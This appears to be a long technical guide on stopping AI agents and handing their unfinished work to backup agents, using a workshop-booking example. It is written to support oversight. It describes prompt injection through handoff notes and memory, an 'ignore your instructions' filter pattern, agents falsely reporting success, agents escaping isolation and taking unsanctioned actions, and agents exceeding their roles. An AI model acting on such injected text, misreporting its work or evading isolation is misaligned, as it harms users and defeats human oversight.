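Neither agent can change anything between steps 1 and 5. A ten-minute pause is harmless when the hold on venue B lasts a day, but a task that can't pause needs a reduced service to cover the gap. After step 5, the backup's requests still have to pass the harness's other checks, because the backup's number doesn't make them correct.

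### When both agents act

Suppose the operator skips the first two steps. The first agent cancels venue A and then pauses. The harness stops receiving the agent's heartbeats, treats it as crashed and starts a backup. When the organiser hears about the interruption, they decide to stay at A after all.

| Time | First agent | Backup agent | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Pauses after cancelling A | – | B on hold |
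| 10:25 | Still paused | Rebooks A for €600 | A booked, B on hold |
| 10:26 | Resumes and emails 40 attendees | Prepares to release B | Attendees expect B |
| 10:27 | Pays B €3,000 | Still preparing | Both venues booked |

Each agent followed the instructions it had. The organiser now has two venues, and the attendees expect the wrong one. Cancelling B loses half the deposit and correcting the emails costs €200, so the collision costs €1,700.

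The agents can also interfere with each other when they agree on the plan. The backup checks B's ledger at 10:26 and finds no deposit. The first agent pays at 10:27 and the backup pays at 10:28, so B has €6,000.

If B supports idempotency keys, a shared key from the journal would prevent the second payment. The key wouldn't help when one agent is rebooking A while the other is paying B, because these are different actions. A fencing token handles both cases, since the gateway rejects the first agent's email and payment whatever they contain.

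During a takeover, the backup could disrupt other agents that have good reason to keep working. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes a broker that checks for such disruption before carrying out an agent's action. It first converts different names for the same resource into one, so an agent can't avoid a lease by using another name. It then allows harmless actions, limits those that would slow another agent down where a safe limit exists, and requires special permission for those that would destroy another agent's work. A similar broker could stop the backup from releasing venue B's room if a separate catering agent were using it.

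### A handoff note for the workshop

In the structured notes in *Handoff Debt*, code filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test command. A model wrote the rest from the event log, including its understanding of the problem, remaining doubts and a recommended next step. The same division suits the workshop because it shows the backup which entries come from receipts and which come from the first agent's own account.

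Suppose the first agent's model becomes unavailable on Tuesday 2 June, just after step 3. The note could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Move the workshop on 12 June from venue A to venue B | Organiser's request |
| Reason for the stop | Model unavailable since 10:10; no sign of misbehaviour | Harness |
| Current holder | Backup agent, number 2; the first agent held number 1 | Harness |
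| Fixed choices | Venue B, 12 June, 40 people | Organiser's approval at 9:40 |
| Already done | B on hold since 10:00; A cancelled at 10:05 | Receipts from both venues |
| Still owed | Pay B the €3,000 deposit; tell all 40 attendees about the new venue | Request, compared with receipts |
| Unclear outcomes | None | Journal has no pending entries |
| Deadline | Hold on B lapses on Wednesday 3 June at 10:00 | B's receipt |
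| Permissions | Read the records; pay B €3,000 once; send the approved announcement once to each attendee | Operator |
| Way back | Rebook A for €600 if the room is free; ask the organiser first | Tool declaration |
| First agent's remarks | "B promised step-free access. The caterer may need the new address." | Unverified |
| If anything differs | Stop and phone the organiser | Operator |

The first agent planned to email the attendees before paying the deposit. The backup must still do both, but it can change the order. It should pay first, because the deposit secures the room, and an announcement sent before a failed payment would need a correction.

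The caterer isn't in the organiser's request, so the backup has no permission to contact them. It should ask the organiser about the remark instead of ignoring it. If the organiser confirms that the caterer needs the new address, the harness can include this in a new list of obligations and extend the backup's permissions.

The note describes the situation when the harness wrote it, and some of it may already be wrong. The instructions that KC and Budathoki gave their backups were to treat notes as historical evidence and verify important claims. Even so, some backups trusted the first agent's interpretation and continued down an unproductive path. Before it pays anything, the workshop backup has to check for itself that:

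- venue B still has the room on hold for 12 June, for 40 people, with a deposit of €3,000
- B's ledger doesn't already show a deposit
- venue A's records show the booking as cancelled
- the outbox and the sent folder contain no announcement
- the account number for the payment matches B's contract
- the attendee list hasn't changed since the first agent read it
- the organiser hasn't sent new instructions.

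The harness must separately confirm that the gateway rejects the first agent's number, because the backup has no safe way to test this.

If B's ledger already shows the deposit, the harness removes the payment from the list. Otherwise, the backup pays, waits for B to confirm the deposit and then sends the announcements. If the email service confirms only 39 of them, the task is still open.

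## How a backup agent can fail along with the first

Even with an accurate handoff note and the right permissions, a backup agent can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose the workshop agent stops because it can't get through venue B's confusing payment form. The operator has tested the backup on hundreds of workshop tasks and it failed only 5% of them, but the first agent could have finished most of those tasks too. In practice, the backup receives only the tasks the first agent didn't finish, and it may well get stuck on the same form.

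### How often both agents fail

Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of the first agent and the backup on the same set of tasks, and let φ be the correlation between their failures. If φ is 0, the two fail independently. If φ is 1, they fail on exactly the same tasks. The chance that both fail on a task is:

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Dividing this by p₁ gives the backup's failure rate on the tasks that the first agent failed. If both agents fail 5% of the time, the results are:

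| φ | Both agents fail | Backup fails after the first agent has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

With φ at 0.5, the backup fails in about half the cases it receives, although its average failure rate is still 5%. Even a small correlation can change the right decision. After step 3 of the workshop's original order, finishing is cheaper than undoing only if the chance of losing the venue is below 12%. If every backup failure loses the venue, the chance stays below 12% only when φ is below about 0.07.

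The backup's average failure rate is a better guide when the first agent stopped for a reason unrelated to the task. If a government order makes the first agent's model unavailable, for example, the unfinished tasks are a fairly ordinary mixture. If the first agent stopped because the task confused it, the operator needs the backup's failure rate on similar tasks. Measuring that rate is slow, because a first agent that fails 5% of the time has to run about 2,000 tasks to produce 100 failures on which to test the backup.

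### From independent programmers to coding agents

In the late 1970s, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The vote is most useful if the programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs do fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities, who had no contact with one another, write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

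Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and each combination wrote one program. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 trial cases before the main test of a million inputs. Of the 48 programs that qualified, 27 made no errors in the main test. But 429 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

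Changing the programming language often made no difference. Ron and colleagues could calculate φ for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Another 40 had no positive correlation. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake, which rewriting the program in another language doesn't correct. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough.

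The figure of 81 out of 146 leaves out 615 pairs in which at least one program never failed, so it doesn't mean that most pairs share their faults. Despite the correlation, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469. But a backup agent doesn't get this benefit, because it works alone after the first agent has failed, with no other agents to outvote it.

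*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adding variety. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 contest problems, with three styles of prompt. The researchers calculated how much a vote among three programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, and then how much of that gain the vote actually achieved.

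| What varied | Share of the gain when all three were the same | Share when they were mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, but even then voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. Average reliability rose only from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. A backup is likely to receive a large share of these cases, because the first agent is also most likely to fail on them.

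The choice of models mattered a good deal. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 98%, and the best pair reached 97%. An operator who picks a backup only because it fails differently may therefore get a worse agent.

Failures that look different can also have the same cause. In one contest problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues traced most of them to the same flawed approach. Operators who compare two agents' failures should look at why each agent failed as well as which tasks it failed.

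### How far the results on code apply to agents

These percentages don't transfer directly to agents. A finished program usually gives the same output for the same input, whereas an agent may succeed on a second attempt. A backup agent also starts from a changed situation. The first agent's unfinished work may make the task harder, or the backup may learn from the journal which approach to avoid.

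There are also reasons to expect more overlap in failures among agents. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independent failures, because each has a clear specification and doesn't depend on other systems. Office tasks have vague instructions and shared tools. But the study didn't include the largest models, and the stronger models it tested had more distinctive failures.

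Studies of agents support the finding that the model matters more than the software around it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models in three agent frameworks and found that each model's mix of failure types varied by less than two to three percentage points between frameworks. A model could have the same mix in two frameworks but fail on different tasks, so this doesn't measure φ. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 agent failures and found specific errors that persisted when the researchers changed the harness or switched to another version of the model. The same model in a new harness, or its predecessor, is therefore a weak backup.

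Even different leading models fail many of the same tasks. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) compared ten models on 157 planning tasks for robots. GPT-6 Astra completed 126. Gemini 4 Argon, the model that complemented it best, still failed 20 of the 31 tasks that Astra failed (about 65%). All ten models failed the same 15 tasks. Each model worked on its own from the beginning, so the comparison doesn't measure any difficulty a backup might have in taking over half-finished work.

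Agreement between the two agents is also weak evidence that they are right. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance on questions with few possible answers. Still, an operator shouldn't treat the backup's approval of the first agent's plan as an independent check.

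An operator can reduce the risk of shared failures by choosing a capable model from another developer and measuring how much its failures overlap with the first model's on similar tasks. This requires a second contract and a separate set of tests, and the operator has to repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

### Shared causes outside the model

Two unrelated models will still fail together if both rely on the same wrong data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the term "epistemic fault domain" for the group of agents that a single fault in their sources can reach. For actions that several agents must approve, the paper counts the fewest faults that could affect enough agents to get an unsafe action approved. If three reviewers all read one monitoring service, that number is one, even if they run on three different models. Adding reviewers doesn't raise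 the number unless the rule also requires more approvals.

In one example, reviewers consider a request to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, although three queries are running. Reviewers who rely on that service have no reason to object, but those who check the network traffic or the database's own status can see the queries.

He and Yu simulated votes in which two of three reviewers had to approve an unsafe action:

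| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 97.3% |
| Three different models | Shared | 96.8% |
| Three copies of one model | Separate | 6.7% |
| Three different models | Separate | 6.7% |

The simulation used no language models. The software decided each vote at random, using probabilities the researchers set. The comparison also left out faults that affect every copy of a model. The finding that using different models hardly helps follows from these choices, so it isn't evidence about real models. The simulation does illustrate how a single bad source can make a varied group fail. He and Yu also specify a benchmark of 120 tasks for testing real models, but report no results from it.

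A backup doesn't vote, but the same reasoning applies if one fault can stop or mislead both agents. In *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), the list of possible shared causes includes training data, prompts, retrieved documents, tools, evidence and providers. In the workshop, the main ones could look like this:

| Shared cause | How both agents fail | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
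| Data | The attendee list is out of date, so both write to the wrong people | Compare it with a second record, such as registration payments | Someone has to maintain the record and resolve differences |
| Tools | The booking tool shows a hold that venue B has already released | Have the backup confirm the hold by another route | A second connection to build, and a slower takeover |
| Credentials | Revoking the organiser's password locks out both agents | Give the backup its own account | Another account to secure and monitor |
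| Provider | One outage makes both models unavailable | Use a model from another company, on other servers | A second contract and more testing |
| Instructions | "Move it to Friday" is ambiguous, and both choose the wrong Friday | Ask the organiser to confirm the date before the task starts | A little of the organiser's time |

Faulty tools are a particular problem because both agents may miss them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that models tend to trust a tool's wrong output when it comes without an error message. Agents may also misjudge a visible failure. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), agents treated lasting faults as temporary and kept retrying with slightly different inputs. Some then answered from what the model had learned in training, which can work for general knowledge but not for checking whether venue B has a free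 room next Friday.

If the cause of the first agent's failure is still present, starting a backup amounts to another retry. *OrchestraBench* (2026) added several kinds of fault to a chain of calculations. The agent could work around a failed tool by doing the calculation itself, but when the fault was misleading material in its context, none of the three models tested recovered, and retrying only delayed detection of the error. A backup that receives the first agent's context also receives any misleading material in it, so the harness should rebuild the context from receipts.

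Reid and colleagues describe how an error spread among four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment. In mid-2025, the agents, which included OpenAI's o3 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, were organising an event when o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. It asked a Claude agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a name that suggested a real export. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent this, but a label showing who had created the file, and from what source, might have.

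Separation between the agents can also fail without the operator knowing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had found a way around their isolation from one another. Operators should therefore test whether the first agent can reach the backup rather than assume the design prevents it.

Finally, a backup may have enough capacity for occasional failures but not for a widespread one. Shavit and colleagues describe a company whose loan chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. If a shared fault stops every chatbot, the employees have a hundred times as much work. There can also be too few backup agents when many tasks need them at once and the provider limits how many can run. The operator can reserve capacity and serve the most urgent tasks first, but has to pay for capacity that is idle most of the time.

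### When the handoff carries an attack

Suppose a fraudster has planted a notice on a web page about venue B, announcing a new bank account for deposits. The workshop agent reads the page, adds the new account number to its remarks and then crashes for an unrelated reason. Nobody suspects an attack, so the harness starts the backup instead of freezing the task. The backup never opens the page, but it finds the fraudster's account number in the handoff note.

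Agents with long-term memory can preserve malicious text in a similar way. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent can store an instruction from a web page as a rule and apply it in a later session, after the original text is gone. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that an agent may refuse a malicious instruction but leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model can act on it. The agents sometimes moved risky instructions to a more trusted place in their memory.

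Shared memory can also cause a backup agent to fail along with the first. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) explains how malicious output from one agent's tool could enter the shared memory of a common agent framework and affect a second agent. The paper analyzes the framework's design and does not report an actual attack.

An instruction to continue the first agent's work may itself make a backup less careful. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a model could adopt an unsafe plan from a predecessor's history even if it resisted the same goal when asked directly. The paper suggests several explanations. The backup may treat the plan as already approved, take the next logical step without reconsidering the decision, or trust a bad plan because accurate observations accompany it. The results don't show which explanation is right.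 Under any of them, the harness should check each action against the user's current instructions and permissions, because a plan in the history isn't an approval.

Filtering the handoff note helps with obvious attacks. Software can remove hidden text and flag phrases such as "ignore your instructions", and a model can look for less direct wording. But the sentence "Venue B has a new account number" could be true, so a filter can identify it as an attack only by comparing the number with a reliable record. The attack can also work on a filter that uses a model. Shavit and colleagues warned that if text can take control of an agent, it could also take control of the AI system monitoring it, and that attacks on one model often work on others with similar training.

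A fixed format limits what the note can contain. If the only fields are the venue, date, amount and receipt numbers, there is no room for a new rule. Reid and colleagues point out, in discussing leaks of confidential data, that such formats reduce the problem without eliminating it. A correctly formatted account number can still be false. They also describe a method in which agents work only with placeholders, and trusted software inserts the real values after checking permission. In the workshop, the backup would ask to pay "venue B's account", and the harness would insert the number from the signed contract, so the fraudster's number would have no effect. But someone has to build a trusted source for each value, and the task has to stop when a venue really does change its account.

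Short, strict notes also leave out useful information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared an agent that kept its full history over eight rounds with a chain of eight agents, each of which left only a 300-character note for the next. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. When each new agent received the complete record, changing agents caused no loss.

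This creates a conflict, because the complete record also contains any malicious text that the first agent read. One compromise is to have a separate copy of the backup's model, with no permission to act, read the record and pass on only answers in fixed fields. The harness then checks those answers against receipts. This approach takes longer and requires an extra model run, and the reading copy can still give a wrong answer. The approach is most worthwhile when the remaining work includes payments or messages that nobody can take back.

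### Failures that the backup adds

A backup can also introduce problems that the first agent didn't have. It may be less capable, especially if a provider has substituted a weaker model. The operator can give a weaker backup a smaller job, such as paying the deposit to secure a room, and leave a person to finish the task. The backup then has fewer opportunities to make things worse.

A backup agent can also fail by trusting the first agent's account of its work. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found false claims of success in 27% of ordinary runs. That share rose to 61% when tasks combined several hazards, such as faulty tools and malicious instructions. The backup thus has another reason to check the first agent's remarks against receipts, although the extra queries delay the takeover.

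The account may also be accurate but too mild. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that handoffs between agents turned firm requirements into warnings or optional checks, even when the issue was still visible in the text. For example, the organiser may have ruled that nobody pays venue B until it confirms step-free access. After a handoff, this could become "access still to be confirmed", and the backup might pay anyway. The harness should copy such requirements word for word and enforce them itself, as it does with the protections that agents can lose during recovery. An outdated rule can hold up the task, so the organiser needs a way to lift it.

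A backup that covers many kinds of task may have far more permissions than any one task needs. This allows a "confused deputy" failure, in which an agent without permission for an action gets another agent to carry it out. If the workshop agent may spend only €3,000 but the backup may spend €50,000, a misled workshop agent could write a larger payment into the handoff note and then stop, leaving the backup to make the payment.

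To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at each delegation and checking them again before every sensitive action. The harness should take the backup's permissions from the original request, not from the note. However, the backup may then lack a permission it legitimately needs. If venue B asks for an extra €50 cleaning fee, the backup has to wait for a person to approve it, and should request that approval well before the hold lapses.

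Even when the gateway prevents both agents from acting at once, the backup can spoil finished work, as some backups did in KC and Budathoki's programming tests. Limiting the backup to the open obligations reduces this risk, but then it can't correct a mistake in a finished announcement and has to report it instead.

### Who stops the backup

The backup can also fail partway through, leaving its own unfinished actions on top of the first agent's. A third agent could then take over, and more agents could follow. If every agent failed 5% of the time and all failures were independent, three agents would all fail on about one task in 8,000. But if 1% of tasks contain a problem that defeats every available agent, adding backups can't bring the joint failure rate below 1%.

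*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this kind of limit on mathematics problems. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the average overlap between pairs predicted only 2.6%. With 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains mathematically why the overlap between pairs isn't enough to predict how often a large group will fail. Two groups can have the same correlation between pairs but different numbers of tasks that most of their members fail. The formula for two agents therefore can't predict how well a chain of backups will work.

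For these reasons, the chain should be short and end with something other than an agent, such as a hold, a script or a person. A cautious design allows one takeover per task and calls someone if the backup fails. The drawback is that a person has to be available, or some tasks remain unfinished overnight.

The backup also needs the same stopping arrangements, journal and compensations as the first agent. Forbidding it to start sub-agents makes it easier to stop, although large jobs then take longer. If the harness that runs both agents crashes, it can't stop either of them, so the program that gives the stop order should run separately from it.

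That program could also fail. A second program could watch it, but then something would have to watch the second program. The short-lived permissions that limit undiscovered sub-agents also solve this problem, because they stop the backup even if every program that should have stopped it has crashed. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits for agents that have lost their supervisor. A limit can cut off a backup in the middle of a payment, so the harness should stop accepting new actions early enough for the last one to finish before the permissions expire.

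### A checklist for independence

An operator should answer these questions separately for each kind of task, because two agents that are independent on one task may share a critical tool on another.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| How often does the backup succeed where the first agent has failed? | Results on those tasks, not an overall average |
| How much do the two models' failures overlap? | A measurement on similar tasks, with the causes compared |
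| Which facts do both agents take from the same source? | A second source for every fact behind a step that is hard to undo |
| Would the backup work without the first agent's tools, password, provider and network? | A trial with each of them switched off in turn |
| Could both agents misread the instructions in the same way? | The user's confirmation of dates, amounts and firm requirements |
| Where does each entry in the handoff note come from? | A receipt or contract for facts, and a clear label on everything else |
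| Can the first agent influence the backup outside the note? | Failed attempts to send it a message or write to its memory |
| What may the backup do that this task doesn't require? | A list of permissions with nothing to spare |
| Is there enough capacity if all the first agents fail together? | Reserved capacity and an order of priority |
| What stops the backup, and what happens to the task then? | A stop that works without its cooperation, and a last fallback that isn't an agent |

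## Testing the stop and the takeover

An operator can answer most questions on an independence checklist only by interrupting the agent on purpose. The journal, the compensations and the shutdown sequence also have to be tested this way, because they can look correct in the design and still fail the first time someone needs them. Testing the workshop agent requires simulated versions of the two venues, the bank and the email service, so that the agent can cancel a room or pay a deposit without real consequences.

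### Forty-five interruptions

The tester interrupts each of the five steps at three points. "Before" means the harness has saved the pending journal entry but hasn't sent the call. "During" means the outside system has acted but its reply hasn't arrived. "After" means the harness has stored the receipt but hasn't begun the next step. At each point the tester tries three reasons for stopping: the user decides to stay at venue A, the harness crashes, or someone suspects that an attacker controls the agent. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 cases.

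All 15 crash cases should end with A cancelled, one €3,000 deposit at B and one announcement sent to each of the 40 attendees. In all 15 cases of suspected compromise, the agent should have lost its access, the journal should be intact, and a named person should know the deadline. The table uses the original order of steps.

| Interruption | User stays at A: end state | Crash: what the fallback has left to do | Suspected compromise: what the person finds |
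|---|---|---|---|
| Before, during or after step 1; before step 2 | A booked, nothing at B | The whole move | A booked |
| During step 2 | A booked, hold on B released | Confirm the hold, then finish the move | A booked, perhaps a hold on B |
| After step 2; before step 3 | A booked, hold on B released | Cancel A, pay B, email everyone | A booked, B on hold |
| During step 3 | A booked, for €600 if the cancellation took effect; B released | Confirm the cancellation, pay B, email everyone | A uncertain, B on hold for less than a day |
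| After step 3; before step 4 | A rebooked for €600, then B released | Pay B, email everyone | B on hold, no firm booking |
| During step 4, with 17 emails sent | A rebooked, 17 corrections sent, B released | Pay B, email the other 23 | No firm booking, 17 people expect B |
| After step 4; before step 5 | A rebooked, 40 corrections sent, B released; €800 | Pay B | No firm booking, 40 people expect B |
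| During step 5 | Payment checked, then A rebooked for €800 or €2,300 if the user accepts the price | Confirm the payment without repeating it | Payment uncertain |
| After step 5 | B booked until the user accepts the €2,300 cost of going back | Report that the move is complete | B booked and paid |

Some rows cover two points because the bookings are the same at both, but the journal differs. Just before step 3, the journal contains a pending entry for a cancellation that the harness never sent. After a crash, that entry looks the same as one for a cancellation that went through without a reply, so the fallback has to ask venue A. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions for harnesses, with tests for each. It reports that Joshi's own harness labels every such call "outcome unknown" after a crash, which is cautious, but someone still has to find out whether the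 call went through.

The tester should then repeat the rebooking cases with venue A already full. The harness passes if it keeps the hold on B and calls the organiser. If the designer has moved the cancellation of A to the end, the table needs new entries, and none of them should leave the workshop without a firm booking.

### Checking that the interruption happened

If a planned fault never occurs, the run looks like a pass. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two of the fault types occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials, although the researchers had attached them to tools that a correct solution would use. Also, 42.1% of all faults came at the first or second step. Stopping that early is harmless in the workshop, so almost any design would pass tests with the same timing.

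Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, ran 7,513 trials of interrupted and uninterrupted tool calls on each of two operating systems. Xu had to count 500 trials on each system as unknown because no record confirmed that the reply had been lost or delayed. Xu ran a further set with those records added. A tester can avoid running extra trials by having the simulated venue log every fault it produces.

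Some failures depend on the exact moment of the stop. Joshi recommends using a simulated model provider that holds a request open, so that the tester can stop the agent partway through a reply. He also recommends repeating the stops most prone to timing faults 30 times. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, a single run misses it 90% of the time, but 30 runs miss it about 4% of the time. The tester also has to cover every mode of the harness. In Joshi's harness, the default tests passed while 32 reference results and six test files for another mode were failing unnoticed.

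A test may not show that recovery works, even if the fault was real and the result was correct. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of what fault tests can prove, points out that an agent can have different information in two runs with the same fault and outcome. The workshop's backup might avoid a second deposit because it checked B's ledger, or because B happened to send a thank-you email. The tester should record what the backup had seen when it decided, and repeat the case without the email.

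### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to last action | From the stop order to the last change that the agent causes in any outside system |
| Actions after the order | Calls that the agent or its sub-agents start after the order, excluding the prepared fallback |
| Unaccounted side effects | Changes in outside systems that the journal doesn't show as complete, plus entries whose outcome nobody has established |
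| Duplicated or missing obligations | Extra payments, messages or bookings, and required ones that never happened |
| Time until the fallback is in charge | From the order until the fallback has access and has accepted the task |
| Harm from false stops | Cost of delays, undoing and missed deadlines when the tester stops healthy runs |

The tester should take the first four from the simulated venues, bank and email service. When Joshi stopped one run mode during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported the command as aborted, but the command kept running and finished in all three attempts. Based on the harness's report, the time to last action was almost zero, but it was really up to 30 seconds. Counting later actions, as Munirathinam did in the halt experiment, has the same weakness if the count includes only actions the harness reports.

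Counting only duplicates would also be misleading. After crashes and repeated requests, Xu's full system repeated an action in none of 200 trials, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. When Xu switched off the part that checks the outside system after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 relevant crash trials the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. When Xu prevented the full system from saving its evidence properly, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved instead of marking them complete. Xu built both the system and the simulated service, so the rates are weak evidence about other products, but the failures are distinct enough to need separate measures.

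To measure the cost of false stops, the tester interrupts healthy runs at random moments and adds up the costs. If there are 20 false stops per 1,000 runs and each costs €50 on average, they add an average of €1 per run.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the tester runs n independent trials without a failure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the upper limit for the true failure rate. At 95% confidence, it is:

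upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A quick approximation is 3 ÷ n, which also gives 2.5% for 120 trials and 1% for 300. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1%. After someone fixes the fault, the count should start again, since the earlier trials tested a different system.

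*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm in medicine, adds that anyone reading a record that shows no harm should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. A tester who reads only the agent's closing message could record 300 successes even if B received some of the deposits twice.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario aren't. If the 120 trials consist of 12 tasks run ten times each, and every task always gives the same result, the tester has only 12 independent observations and the upper bound is 22%. Real agents vary between runs, so the correct bound lies somewhere between 2.5% and 22%, but repeating the same 12 tasks more times won't show how the agent behaves on other tasks.

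Xu's thousands of trials came from only 24 constructed cases. When replies were lost or delayed, the full system repeated fewer actions than a simpler one. Calculated over individual trials, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. But those trials used only 12 cases, and the full system did better in eight and tied in four. Calculated over cases, the probability is about 0.008 if the cases are independent, which Xu warns nobody has established.

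An agent's results on one kind of fault are also a poor guide to its results on another. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents, produced 12 types of fault ten times each. GPT-4.1 mini passed 89 of the 120 tests, including all ten for each of four fault types but only one of the ten for another.

The 45 workshop cases are useful for finding design errors, but the tester can't estimate a failure rate from them because they were chosen deliberately. The tester needs about 300 different tasks to estimate a rate, with varied venues, prices and attendee lists, and should stop each task at a random moment.

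### When the backup gets only easy cases

Testing a backup on ordinary tasks can miss its weakness on the hard ones it will actually receive. Suppose 5% of tasks are hard, and the backup fails 40% of those but none of the others. If the operator tests it on 40 randomly chosen tasks, about two will be hard. The backup has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of passing all 40, so the operator could easily approve it.

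A better test set comes from the first agent's own failures. Each time it stops without finishing, the harness can save the journal, the handoff note and the state of the simulated services, so the tester can later start the backup from the same point. The set should include tasks with misleading notes, missing receipts and tight deadlines. The tester can invent failures until there are enough real ones, but people tend to invent problems they have already prepared for.

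### Drills for teams of agents

Tests of one agent can miss what several do together. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a November 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire, proposes a stand-down drill. Someone orders the agents to stop while they are working as a team, and the organisation checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. The article recommends that organisations withhold system access until the agents pass. It cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as one reason.

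*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky's opinion piece for network operators, describes a similar drill in more detail. A test agent begins several harmless simulated changes, and someone withdraws its permission halfway, while a message to a supplier and an account update are still queued. A separate check then establishes whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Neither article reports results from such a drill.

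For the workshop, the drill should include a sub-agent that is sending emails and an announcement scheduled for the next morning. The tester has to advance the simulated clock past the scheduled time, because a check one minute after the stop would be too early to show whether the announcement still goes out. If the agent has asked another company's agent to arrange catering, the drill can show only that the withdrawal message went out, because, as Reid and colleagues explain, an organisation can't directly control agents that belong to someone else.

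The drill should also time how quickly people can stop the agent. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military systems, proposes that operators must be able to interrupt an action within the time the mission requires. It describes an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet. After detecting unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. An agent that acts every 4 seconds can take 900 actions in that time.

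The people who take over need practice too. AWS recommends both discussions and full rehearsals, which uncover different problems. In a discussion, staff may notice that venue A's phone number is out of date or that a step is missing, but the clerk will discover that rebooking takes 40 minutes instead of ten only by doing it in a rehearsal. AWS advises using the results to revise the procedure as well as to train staff.

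### How agents ask for help

A takeover by a person can fail because the agent's request for help is too vague. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) examined this in simulated healthcare work. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve tasks, such as registering patients in an emergency department, and ran each task five times per model, for 120 runs. In each run, they described light, then medium, then heavy disruption, leaving the earlier problems unresolved. The models wrote down what they would do, and the researchers categorized the plans.

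| What the plan contained | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human support | 10 of 120 | 111 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Completion that depends on a person | 0 of 120 | 54 of 120 | 88 of 120 |

As disruption grew, the agents relied less on their own fallbacks, such as trying again or using another tool. These fallbacks appeared in 104 plans under light disruption and 31 under heavy. In all 120 plans under heavy disruption, the agent sought human support, but it made a concrete request to an identifiable role or team in only 62. In 49, the agent went beyond its assigned role. For example, a registration agent gave first-aid instructions.

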